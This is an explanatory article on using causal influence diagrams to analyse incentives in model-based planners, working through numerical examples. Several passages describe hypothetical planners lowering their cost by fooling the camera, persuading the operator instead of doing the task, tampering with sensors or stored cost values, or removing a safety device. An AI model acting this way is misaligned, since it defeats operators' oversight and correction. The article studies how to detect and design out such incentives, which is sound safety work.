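# Causal influence diagram analysis of incentives in model-based planners

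## Model-based planners and causal influence diagrams

A model-based planner is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Its world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. It also has a cost, a number that should be low for the states its users want and high for the states they don't. The planner runs many possible courses of action through the world model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Control engineers have used forward models in this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. Using a neural network that has learned from video as the world model is newer.

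A causal influence diagram is a graph of such a system and its surroundings. Nodes stand for decisions, costs and other variables, and arrows stand for causal influence or for information that reaches a decision. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used these diagrams to work out from the graph's structure alone which parts of the world a system could gain by influencing and which parts its decisions would respond to. For a planner, the delicate cases are the things that determine its own cost, including the operator, who sets, corrects or stops the planner, and the cost inputs, which are the sensor readings or state estimates from which the planner computes its cost.

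### The planning loop

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out a planner of this kind in some detail. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. A perception module turns the current sensor readings into an estimate of the present state, s[0].
2. An actor module puts forward a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, feeding each prediction back in to get the next: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
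4. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, going back through steps 2 to 4 as often as it needs to.
6. The planner executes the first action of the best sequence (or the first few), reads its sensors again and starts over.

In one line, the planner chooses

a[0], …, a[T−1] to minimise Σ C(s[t]), summed over t = 1, …, T,

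where C is the cost and every s[t] in the sum is a predicted state. Suppose a robot's gripper starts 9 cm from a cup, the cost is the distance in centimetres, and the planner looks three actions ahead. A plan that closes the gap steadily gives predicted distances of 6, 3 and 0, a total of 9. A plan that waits for one step and then hurries gives 9, 4 and 0, a total of 13. The planner takes the first plan, makes only its first move, checks where the gripper and the cup now are, and plans afresh.

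Because the sum contains only predictions, the planner can compare actions without trying any of them. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, give this as the difference from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that its actual actions bring. (A reward, or a utility, is a cost with the sign reversed. Much of the literature speaks of maximising reward where a planner minimises cost, and the mathematics is the same.)

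Recent planners vary this procedure slightly. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the cost over all predicted steps, as LeCun does. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) scores only the last predicted state, so the two plans for the gripper would tie at zero. This is equivalent to setting C to zero at every earlier step, so the same formula covers both. The search in step 5 also varies. If the cost changes smoothly with the actions, the planner can use gradient descent. Many systems instead use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats. Maes and colleagues justify the replanning in step 6 on the grounds that errors accumulate when a world model runs on its own predictions, which makes its forecasts less reliable the further ahead they extend.

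*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes running the loop on two real robot arms, in labs that were new to the model. The part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions had learned from about 62 hours of video of such an arm, with no labels for the task or for success. The researchers set each task by giving the planner a photograph of the desired final scene. An encoder, a network that turns an image into a block of numbers, processed this photograph and the camera's current view. The cost was the distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's encoding. The planner took 16 seconds per action, with 800 samples in each of ten rounds of search. Averaged over the two labs, with ten trials per task in each, the arm reached a target position every time, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80%. For that last task, the researchers also had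 to supply two intermediate photographs because planning the whole task at once was too hard.

So the goal comes from outside, at the moment of planning. The world model in *LeWorldModel* also learns only from recorded observations and actions, with no reward or task description, and the same trained model can then be used with any goal image. The planner chooses among plans using only a single number, a cost computed from the goal image. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the basic cost is the average squared difference across 256 image patches with 1,280 values each, or about 330,000 comparisons.

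### LeCun's modules

LeCun's architecture is a proposal for a far more general machine than these robot arms, and its cost has more structure. The world model has two jobs, to predict future states and to fill in what perception has missed about the present one. The cost module has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a set of fixed terms that score the immediate state. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force on its body, low energy reserves and dangerous heat, as well as social drives such as a cost on human pain. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. A short-term memory stores the data it learns from, which are past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. The critic lets the planner account for consequences beyond the last step it simulates, but the planner then relies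 on a learned estimate.

In the loop above, the actor searches for the lowest-cost action sequence. LeCun also gives it a reactive mode that skips the search and uses a policy network to map the estimated state directly to an action. The policy can learn by imitating the results of earlier planning. The planning mode is the relevant one here because its prediction and cost are explicit.

The configurator is the executive. It takes input from all the other modules and adjusts them for the task at hand: what perception should attend to, what the world model should simulate, and how the cost should weigh its terms. Both IC and TC are weighted sums,

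IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s),

and the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. This qualifies the word "fixed". LeCun holds that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, so that behaviour does not drift. Yet if the weights move from task to task, the cost of a given state moves with them, even though each term stays as it was. Immutability in this sense is also a rule about training. The terms and the weights still have to sit somewhere, in a chip or a file, and whether the planner's own actions could reach that place is a separate matter. The settings, stored somewhere in the physical world, that fix which cost a given state receives are the planner's cost parameters.

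The configurator is also the least developed part. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed how to construct and train it among the open problems. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, have since built one piece of it, an encoder that uses a written task description to focus on the relevant objects. In scenes with eight moving lookalikes of the target, their system kept on average 83.8% of the success rate it had in clean scenes, against 42.0% for the systems they compared it with. But their configurator only selects what the planner perceives. The goal is still an image that comes from outside, and in current systems of this type a person does most of what LeCun assigns to the configurator. LeCun's later version, in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), keeps the same loop but divides the cost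 into a task objective and immutable "guardrail" objectives meant to ensure safety.

### Causal models and interventions

To ask what a planner could gain by changing something, one needs a model that distinguishes causes from things that merely occur together. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, start from a standard example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar can set off an alarm, so can a small earthquake, and when the alarm rings the security company may call. As a graph:

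burglar → alarm ← earthquake, and alarm → call.

The arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The graph gives only the structure, and a structural causal model adds how each variable gets its value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four parts: the variables in the graph; an outside variable for each of them, representing everything the graph leaves out; a function for each variable in the graph, which computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its outside variable; and a probability distribution over the outside variables, which are independent of one another. All the randomness comes from the outside variables. Once they have values, the functions determine everything else, so one can hold the outside variables fixed, change a single thing and ask what would have happened instead.

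An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone, so it can change only X and the variables downstream of it. This is different from observing that X equals x. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and either one always triggers the alarm, which otherwise stays silent. A homeowner who hears the alarm should put the chance of a burglar at about one half. If the homeowner sets it off with the test button, which is do(alarm = on), the chance of a burglar stays at one in a thousand, because the intervention has cut the alarm off from its usual causes. The security company may still call, because its call depends on the alarm.

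Causal influence follows the direction of the arrows in a graph, but information can also travel against them. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, illustrate the difference with rain and wet ground. Each is evidence of the other, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. Finding out what a variable can influence therefore only requires following the arrows forward. Finding out what it carries information about requires a further rule, d-separation, whose result depends on what one already knows. Any path through a graph, whichever way its arrows point, can be broken into three-node pieces of only three kinds.

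- A chain, such as burglar → alarm → call. The call is evidence of a burglar. To someone who already knows whether the alarm rang, the call adds nothing, so knowing the middle node blocks the path.
- A fork, such as forecast ← weather → grass. The forecast and the state of the grass go together because the weather affects both. Once the weather itself is known, the forecast has nothing more to tell about the grass, and the path is again blocked.
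- A collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Here the rule turns round. Burglaries and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other until one learns that the alarm rang. Then news of an earthquake explains the ringing, and with the numbers above the chance of a burglar drops from a half back to one in a thousand. Knowing the middle node, or something downstream of it such as the call, opens the path.

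Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked at some point, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated variables are independent given the known variables, whatever the model's parameters. If the variables are d-connected, at least one choice of parameters makes them dependent. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger assumption than including one, which only allows for dependence. For the same reason, a graph can rule out an incentive but cannot by itself show that one exists.

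### Decisions, costs and information links

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes represent the choices of the system under study. Everitt and colleagues draw them as rectangles in the 2019 paper. Utility nodes, drawn as octagons, represent what the system optimises. For a planner, these are costs, and the planner minimises their sum. All other variables are chance nodes (renamed structure nodes in the 2021 paper), drawn as circles or rounded boxes.

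An arrow into a decision is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. It shows that the system knows the value of that variable when it chooses. The system has to choose without seeing any variable that lacks such a link, even if that variable greatly affects the outcome.

The running example in the 2019 paper is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility (equivalently, the program minimizes any shortfall in fitness). The right recommendation depends on the person's physical activity, but the program can observe only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, physical activity has arrows to the step count and to fitness, the step count has an information link to the recommendation, and the recommendation has an arrow to fitness. The diagram can also include an estimate of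 the distance walked, which other software calculates from the step count alone. This estimate is correlated with physical activity, and so with fitness, but the path connecting them runs through the step count, which the program already observes. Given the step count and the recommendation, the estimate is therefore d-separated from fitness, and the program can ignore it.

Decision nodes also differ from the other nodes in that the model contains no function for them. The system supplies that function, called its policy, which maps its observations to its actions. Once the policy is fixed, the diagram becomes a structural causal model, in which questions about interventions and counterfactuals have definite answers. An optimal policy minimizes expected total cost. The 2021 paper covers only diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a multi-step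 task.

### From advising decision-makers to predicting them

Decision analysts, who help companies and governments with hard choices, developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s, decades before the diagrams were used to analyse planners' incentives. They wanted a compact alternative to decision trees, whose branches multiply with every added variable. Ronald Howard of Stanford University had already defined the value of information in 1966, as a measure of how much a fact is worth to someone about to make a decision, and he and James Matheson published the standard account of the diagrams in 1984. The analyst drew a diagram of the client's situation, solved for the best choice and recommended it. A common convention required arrows to be causal only downstream of the decisions, where the client needed to know what a decision would change, and allowed them to represent correlations elsewhere.

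Two later developments made the new use possible. Around the turn of the century, statisticians and computer scientists worked out how to use d-separation to tell from the graph alone that an observation is useless to a decision. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid combined influence diagrams with Pearl's style of structural causal model, so that every arrow had a causal reading. Everitt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, drew on both in 2019 to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system already trained or programmed to optimise something. The 2021 paper calls this inverting the perspective, since analysts had traditionally solved the diagram to find out what a client should choose. Everitt and colleagues assume that the system will choose well by its own measure, and ask which variables its choice would depend on and which it would act through.

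The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the system optimises its objective well, since a system that optimises badly may do none of what its diagram implies. This assumption is easier to justify for planners than for many trained systems, where we can only guess what they optimise, if anything. A planner has an explicit cost function and explicitly searches for its minimum, though the search is approximate and minimises the cost predicted by the world model, which may be wrong.

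The robot arm's cost comes from a camera image and a goal photograph, and both the camera and the operator who supplies the photograph are part of the arm's environment. Holding a print of the goal photograph in front of the lens would give about as low a cost as finishing the job. So would getting the operator to supply a new goal photograph that shows the scene as it already is. An arm that searches one action ahead, with a model trained on short clips of tabletop motion, will not find such plans, but a planner with a longer horizon and a world model that covers cameras and people might. The diagram for a given design must therefore show whether a path runs from the planner's decision to its cost through the operator or the cost inputs, so that the planner could lower the cost by acting on them, and which design changes would cut that path.

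## The incentives and how to read them from a graph

A path from the planner's decision through the operator to the cost is one of several patterns in a diagram that have an exact meaning. Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have in relation to a decision D and the planner's total cost C:

- X has value of information if the planner could do better by observing X before it decides.
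- X has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in reaction to some change in X.
- X has value of control if the planner could do better by setting X freely, whether or not its actions can reach X.
- X has an instrumental control incentive if the planner's decision can alter its cost by way of X.

Whether X has one of these properties depends on all the numbers in the causal model. The graphical test for each property uses only the arrows, so it can establish only whether a diagram admits the property, meaning that at least one set of numbers consistent with the graph produces it.

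The calorie program can illustrate all four. Suppose that it observes the distance estimate as well as the step count, and that its recommendation affects fitness through what the person actually eats. With the shortfall in fitness as the cost, the arrows are:

- physical activity → step count → distance estimate
- step count → recommendation ← distance estimate
- recommendation → calories eaten → cost ← physical activity

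### What reaches the decision

Value of information compares the lowest expected cost the planner can achieve with and without sight of X. X has it if

min E_π[C] over policies π that may use X < min E_π[C] over policies π that may not,

where E_π[C] is the expected total cost under policy π. The definition leaves out everything downstream of the decision, since the planner cannot observe a result before choosing its cause. For the graphical test, one draws an information link from X to D if there is none yet. The diagram admits value of information for X exactly when X is then d-connected to a cost node downstream of D, given D and everything else the planner observes. Physical activity meets this condition, because it has an arrow straight to the cost and the step count is only an imperfect sign of it. The distance estimate does not.

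Everitt and colleagues call a useless observation like the distance estimate nonrequisite. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Here, that removes only the link from the distance estimate to the recommendation.

There is a response incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε. Here D(ε) is the decision the policy makes when the outside variables have the values ε, and Dₓ(ε) is the decision it would make if an intervention also set X to x. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. The program never observes physical activity, but there is a directed path from activity to the program's decision through the step count. A response incentive can be desirable. For example, an operator would like every optimal policy to respond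 to a stop button.

A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues show both cases with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, and affects grades only through the school. Race has a response incentive because a change of race would change the school and therefore the prediction. It has no value of information because it adds nothing once the university knows the school. If the university stops using the school, race has value of information, since knowing it would improve the prediction. But there is no longer a response incentive on race, because no path leads from it to the prediction.

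### What reaches the cost

To define value of control, Everitt and colleagues let the planner replace the function that determines X with any function g of the same inputs. X has value of control if

min E_π[C_g] over π and g < min E_π[C] over π,

where C_g is the cost after the replacement. A diagram admits it exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a cost. The path may run through the decision itself. The step count has value of control in this way, since a more accurate tracker would lead to better recommendations.

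This property does not depend on what the planner can actually do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. The paper therefore uses a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical inside another hypothetical, to build a definition that also depends on what the decision can affect.

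Their example is a lecturer who has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects the students' test results partly through attendance. Suppose the lecture is not online. One can work out what attendance would have been if it were, and then ask how the students would have done with that attendance but still without an online lecture. The answer isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through attendance. (Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect.) For a planner, the steps are:

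1. Let the planner follow an optimal policy, and note its decision and the values of the outside variables.
2. Work out X_d, the value that X would have had if the planner had chosen d instead.
3. Return to the original decision, set X to X_d, and let this change run on to the cost. The result is C with X set to its value under decision d, written C_{X_d}.

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there are observations o that can occur and an alternative decision d such that

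E_π\*[C_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π\*[C | o].

A diagram admits the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from D through X to a cost. The results of the four tests for the calorie program are below.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | admits | admits | admits | rules out |
| Step count | admits | admits | admits | rules out |
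| Distance estimate | rules out | rules out | rules out | rules out |
| Calories eaten | not defined | rules out | admits | admits |

### Why a missing path is conclusive and a present one is not

If no directed path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the planner decides, so X_d equals X and setting X to X_d changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a cost, then the cost stays the same whatever value X takes. In both cases C_{X_d} equals C for every policy and every choice of numbers, so there can be no instrumental control incentive.

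There is a response incentive on X only if every optimal policy responds to X. The planner can ignore useless observations without doing worse, so at least one optimal policy uses only the links in the minimal reduction. If no path leads from X to D in that reduction, this policy does not respond to X, so there is no response incentive on X.

When the path is present, Everitt and colleagues prove by construction that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. For the instrumental control incentive, the planner chooses 0 or 1, every node on the path copies the node before it, the cost equals the number that reaches it, and everything off the path is zero. The only optimal decision is 0, at a cost of 0. Setting X to the value it would have had under decision 1 raises the cost to 1, so the incentive is present. With the same arrows but a cost function that gives X a weight of zero, the incentive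 would disappear. Because the construction works for any graph with the right path, no test using the arrows alone could rule out more cases than checking for the path does.

Value of information needed a separate proof of this kind, because d-connection guarantees only that the cost can depend on X. If bad weather adds 3 to the cost of every action, for example, the weather helps to predict the cost, but observing it does not change which action is best. Everitt and colleagues had to show that the numbers in the model can be set so that observing X helps in choosing an action, and they say theirs is the first correct proof.

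How often an incentive is present when the graph allows one is an open question. Variables that are d-connected are known to be dependent for almost all parameter values, and Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), suggests that a similar result may hold for incentives. If so, a path would nearly always mean that an incentive of some size exists.

These theorems cover a single decision, whereas a planner that replans at every step makes many. An incentive at one decision can depend on what the planner does at the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. If the planner has entered 9 as the first digit, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the planner has entered 8, there is no such incentive, because nothing it does next makes any difference. The theorems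 can still be used to rule out an incentive when there are many decisions. To do this, one turns all the other decisions into chance nodes and applies the single-decision test. If the test rules out the incentive, it is absent however the planner acts at the other decisions.

### A planner that can clean or persuade

The definition of an instrumental control incentive is weaker than its name suggests, as a small example shows. A household planner has two plans. It can clean the room, which gives S = 1 and X = 0, or it can persuade the operator to accept the room as it is, which gives S = 0 and X = 1. Its cost is

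C = 12 − 6S − 7X.

The diagram has two paths, D → S → C and D → X → C. Cleaning costs 6 and persuading costs 5, so the planner persuades. To check for an incentive on X, we keep the decision to persuade, which leaves S = 0, but set X to 0, its value under cleaning. This change raises the cost from 5 to 12, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

If we change the 7 to a 5, cleaning still costs 6 and persuading costs 7, so the planner cleans and leaves the operator alone. The incentive remains, because keeping S = 1 from cleaning and setting X to 1, its value under persuasion, would reduce the cost from 6 to 1.

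This happens because the definition requires only that the two costs differ, in either direction. In the original version, the best plan's cost would rise if it lost its effect on the operator. In the changed version, its cost would fall if it also had an effect on the operator that no available plan could combine with a clean room. Any nonzero weight on X gives an instrumental control incentive on X in this example. Both versions also have one on S, which is harmless because the designer wanted a clean room. Such an incentive on the operator therefore shows that the planner's decision can affect the operator and that the cost would change as a result, but it does not show that the planner's best plan is to manipulate the operator.

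### Intention

The instrumental control incentive does not show whether an effect is the reason for choosing a plan. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to capture this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Their basic idea is that a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

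In terms of cost, take a chosen policy π and an alternative π′. Let Y be a set of variables, and let Y_π be the values they have under π. The policy π intentionally causes those values if

E_π′[C_{Y_π}] ≤ E_π[C]

and no smaller set would do. In words, the alternative costs no more than the chosen policy once it gets the outcomes Y for free. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out side effects. Y can contain several variables because several reasons may be necessary together. Someone might give to charity only because it helps people, impresses friends and also reduces a tax bill.

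The definition gives different results for the two versions of the household planner. With a weight of 7 on X, the planner persuades the operator, at a cost of 5. If the operator's acceptance were certain, cleaning would have a lower cost, 12 − 6 − 7 = −1, so the planner intends to persuade the operator. With a weight of 5, the planner cleans the room, at a cost of 6. If the alternative plan, persuading, were given the X = 0 that goes with cleaning, the room would not be clean and the operator would not accept. Its cost would be 12, which is still more than 6, so X is not the reason for the choice. If the alternative were given the clean room instead, its cost would fall to 1, so the planner intends to clean the room and has no intention regarding the operator.

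Intention distinguishes cases that an instrumental control incentive does not, but the arrows alone don't show the difference. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test is the same for both, a directed path from D through X to a cost. Telling the two versions of the household planner apart requires the numbers in the system's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate why that model matters with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not believe that running over this pedestrian would kill his uncle.

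This requirement is easier to meet for a planner than for most systems because the numbers are in its world model and cost function. In principle, one could fix X in the world model, rerun the search and see whether the planner still prefers the same plan. But if the world model has learned its own encoding of the world, someone would first have to find which part of that encoding represents the operator's acceptance.

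For systems whose beliefs are hidden, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, which makes the outcome certain in the real environment and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to a game-playing program that had learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was in training. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running there.

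The behavioural version agrees with the original definition only under the strong assumptions that the system acts optimally under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. The intervention may also change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues also consider that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about, or that the added sentence may have shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless.

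Carey calls this concept additive intent, because it adds an outcome to the worse plan, and proposes a subtractive counterpart, which removes the outcome from the chosen plan and checks whether that plan loses its whole advantage. With a weight of 7 on X, persuading without any effect on the operator would have a cost of 12, which is worse than cleaning at 6, so there is subtractive intent regarding X. With a weight of 5, giving X its value under persuasion would make cleaning less costly, so there is no subtractive intent. The calculation for an instrumental control incentive is similar, since it starts from the same plan and makes the same change. However, any change in cost is enough for the incentive, while subtractive intent requires a loss at least as large as the plan's lead over the alternative.

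### Side effects

Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive because definitions based on means to an end leave out side effects. An impact incentive concerns variables that an agent's optimal behaviour will affect, whether as a means or as a side effect. For example, Bob's fire destroyed Alice's car whether or not he intended it. The June 2025 revision of the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues also includes the impact incentive.

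The definition compares optimal policies with a baseline policy π₀, such as doing nothing. It needs a measure of distance δ between values of X and a threshold k above zero. There is an impact incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π,

δ(X_π(ε), X_π₀(ε)) > k for some values ε of the outside variables.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on X exactly when X and at least one cost are both downstream of D. (The thesis, as printed, limits the definition to variables that are not downstream of D, which must be a slip because it contradicts the theorem.) X does not need a path to the cost. Suppose the household planner's vacuum cleaner wakes a neighbour, and the neighbour's sleep does not affect the cost. There can be no instrumental control incentive on the neighbour's sleep, but there can be an impact incentive, because every optimal plan may involve the noise.

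If X is not downstream of D, it has the same value under every policy, so there can be no impact incentive on it. If no cost is downstream of D, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. Because the test requires so little, a diagram will admit an impact incentive on nearly everything the planner can affect. A more specific answer requires choosing a baseline and a distance and then calculating, and a different baseline can change the answer.

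Carey and colleagues noted in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender system might have no incentive to control its users' opinions but a strong incentive to control something correlated with them, and the same posts would then influence both. Similarly, if a planner has no instrumental control incentive on its operator, it lacks one reason to influence the operator but might still do so.

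### Changes of name since 2019

The original papers use the same words for different things. In 2019, a variable with positive value of information had an "observation incentive" and one with positive value of control had an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that these definitions overstate what shapes behaviour. They gave the examples of the chess program and a pilot who would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude although the sensors are beyond repair. They introduced the response incentive and the "control incentive" alongside the old concepts.

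In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive and went back to the decision analysts' terms, value of information and value of control, for the two concepts from 2019. Carey's thesis keeps all of these names. Readers are most likely to confuse value of control with the "control incentive" of 2020, but only the 2020 concept requires that the planner's decision can influence the variable. The 2020 paper describes a diagram as "compatible with" an incentive, while later work uses "admits".

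### Strength

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results do not help compare the strength of incentives. The diagram would be the same whether the household planner's cost gave X a weight of 0.001 or 7, and in both cases there would be an instrumental control incentive on the operator.

The value of control can be calculated once the numbers are known, but its size can also mislead. With a weight of 5 on X, free control over the operator's acceptance would cut the planner's cost from 6 to 1, yet the planner still cleans. It chooses by comparing the lowest-cost plan that works through the operator with the lowest-cost plan that does not. If the weight on X is w, persuading has a cost of 12 − w and cleaning has a cost of 6, so the planner switches to persuasion when w rises above 6, even though the arrows in the graph stay the same.

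Finding such a point takes detailed knowledge of the cost function and of what each action does. Carey observes that people who know this much may not need the graphical tests, since they can calculate the property they care about directly. People who know too little about which variables influence which others cannot apply the tests. Carey considers the tests most useful when experts know which variables affect which others but not by how much. Designers of a planner are often in this position, because many of the arrows follow from their own design choices.

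## Drawing the diagram for a planner

Designers can draw several diagrams of the same planner, and the graphical tests may give a different answer for each. A diagram can show either the world the planner acts in or the internal model it uses to try out plans. The answer can also depend on which variable the cost depends on directly, and on whether the diagram shows a single decision or a new one each time the planner replans.

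### The world it acts in and the world it plans in

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws two diagrams for every system. The first shows the learning world, normally the real one, in which the system acts and collects data. At each step t, the state S_t and the action A_t determine the next state, and the system adds what happened to its observational record, O_t. The action may depend on both the current state and the record:

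S_t → A_t ← O_t, and S_t → S_{t+1} ← A_t.

A learning algorithm 𝓛 turns the record o into a world model, L = 𝓛(o), a prediction function that should approximate how the environment changes from one state to the next.

The second diagram shows the planning world, or planning model, in which the planner evaluates its plans. It starts from the current state s, uses L in place of the real environment, has decision nodes for the future actions, and includes the costs. Solving it gives an optimal policy, π\*_p. Holtman's factual planner is the system whose policy in the learning world is

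π(o, s) = π\*_p(s), with L = 𝓛(o).

The planner finds the best policy for the planning world, looks up that policy's action for the current state, and performs the action in the learning world. At the next step it builds a new planning world from the new state and the longer record. Holtman also covers planners that finish learning before they start work, for which L stays at 𝓛(o₀), and planners that must estimate the current state from their sensors. The robot arm with the goal photograph fits both descriptions.

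The tests for control incentives apply only to the planning world, because the learning world contains no costs. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the argument that any sufficiently intelligent planner will have an incentive to remove a safety device that prevents it from reaching a lower cost. That argument depends on assigning the planning world's cost to the machine in the learning world. One can give that machine its own cost, such as 0 when it follows its policy and 1 otherwise, but then every machine minimises its cost perfectly, whatever it does. The argument does hold for a factual planner with a good world model, because its planning world also includes the safety device and its effects.

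The household planner shows the effect of removing a path from the planning world. With a cost of 12 − 6S − 7X (S for a clean room, X for the operator's acceptance), it persuaded the operator at a cost of 5 instead of cleaning at a cost of 6. Suppose the designers delete the arrow from the decision to X in the planning world and fix X at 0. The predicted cost of persuading rises to 12 and that of cleaning stays at 6, so the planner cleans. No directed path now runs from the decision through X to the cost, so there is no longer an instrumental control incentive on the operator's acceptance.

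A third plan is to clean while telling the operator how well it is going. In reality, this talk would win the operator over, so the plan's true cost is 12 − 6 − 7 = −1. In the planning world it costs 6, the same as cleaning in silence, so the planner has no reason to prefer or avoid it. If the planner happens to break the tie in favor of talking, the operator will still be won over, because deleting an arrow from the planner's model doesn't change how the real operator responds.

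Holtman calls a system that plans with a deliberately inaccurate model of the world a counterfactual planner. The simplest one plans only N steps ahead, although it goes on acting indefinitely, so an action whose benefits come only after those N steps has no path to a cost node. Holtman's designs for a stop button and for a terminal where people enter new goals also rely on paths missing from the planning model.

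These designs aim at indifference. A planner is indifferent to X if its lowest achievable expected cost in the planning world stays the same whatever values one assigns to X. If X is downstream of the decisions, this is guaranteed when no path runs from a decision through X to the cost. Indifference is stronger than having no instrumental control incentive. The calorie program has no such incentive on a person's physical activity because it can't affect that activity, but it isn't indifferent to it, since activity changes how well the program can do.

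A planner that is indifferent to X may still damage it. The planner may be indifferent to a device's signal but have a use for the metal in the device. The learned function L may be wrong where it matters, or the planner may try a random action in order to learn. Holtman lists these three failures and doubts that any technique can eliminate the risk.

A path can also be missing by accident, because the model has not learned it. This is presumably true of the path through the operator in the robot arm's planning world. A planner that keeps learning gets a new L at every step, so the path may appear once its record contains enough examples of people reacting to it, even if no one changes the design.

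### Where the planner gets its cost

The household planner's cost depended directly on the condition of the room. The designers of a real planner have to choose the cost function's input, and each choice gives a different graph.

1. The planner may score the predicted state of the room itself: decision → room → cost ← cost parameters.
2. It may score predicted sensor readings: decision → room → reading → cost ← cost parameters, with a further arrow from the decision to the reading, because the planner could act on the sensor.
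3. It may predict a number that some other process will write into memory, and take that number as the cost: decision → room → reading → number → cost, and cost parameters → number. Here the decision may also have arrows to the reading, the parameters and the number.

The first design requires a world model whose states people can interpret. Holtman's example is a model made up of a long list of physical objects with their positions and movements. If the encoding is learned, the states may be almost a black box, in which case the designers have to extract predicted sensor readings from them and compute the cost from those readings. Although the formula C(s[t]) suggests the first design, the robot arm belongs with the second because its "states" are encodings of what the camera would show.

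Holtman illustrates the second design with a planner that makes paperclips. A sensor counts them and sends the count to the input registers of the planner's computer, and the planner's cost falls as the predicted count in those registers rises. An accurate world model would therefore also include the sensor and the registers, and the planner could lower its predicted cost by altering either of them without making any paperclips.

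In the third design, a physical machine computes the number, using whatever cost parameters it contains at the time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this with a separate parameter node at each time step, whereas the standard diagram of reinforcement learning has one parameter that never changes. In the graphs for the first two designs, the planner instead applies its current parameters to everything it predicts.

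For a single pass of planning, the test for instrumental control incentives gives these results:

| The cost comes from | Room | Reading | Stored number | Cost parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted states | admits | rules out | rules out | rules out |
| Sensor readings | admits | admits | rules out | rules out |
| A stored number | admits | admits | admits | admits |

A modeller could have hidden all these differences by drawing the room, the camera and the memory as one node called "state". All three designs would then have the graph decision → state → cost, and each would admit an instrumental control incentive on the state. That result is correct but doesn't help tell the designs apart. Everitt and Kumar's group describe the choice of nodes as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. But some nodes have to stay in the graph. If a person's preferences shape all the feedback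 they give, for example, a graph without those preferences can't explain why the pieces of feedback agree.

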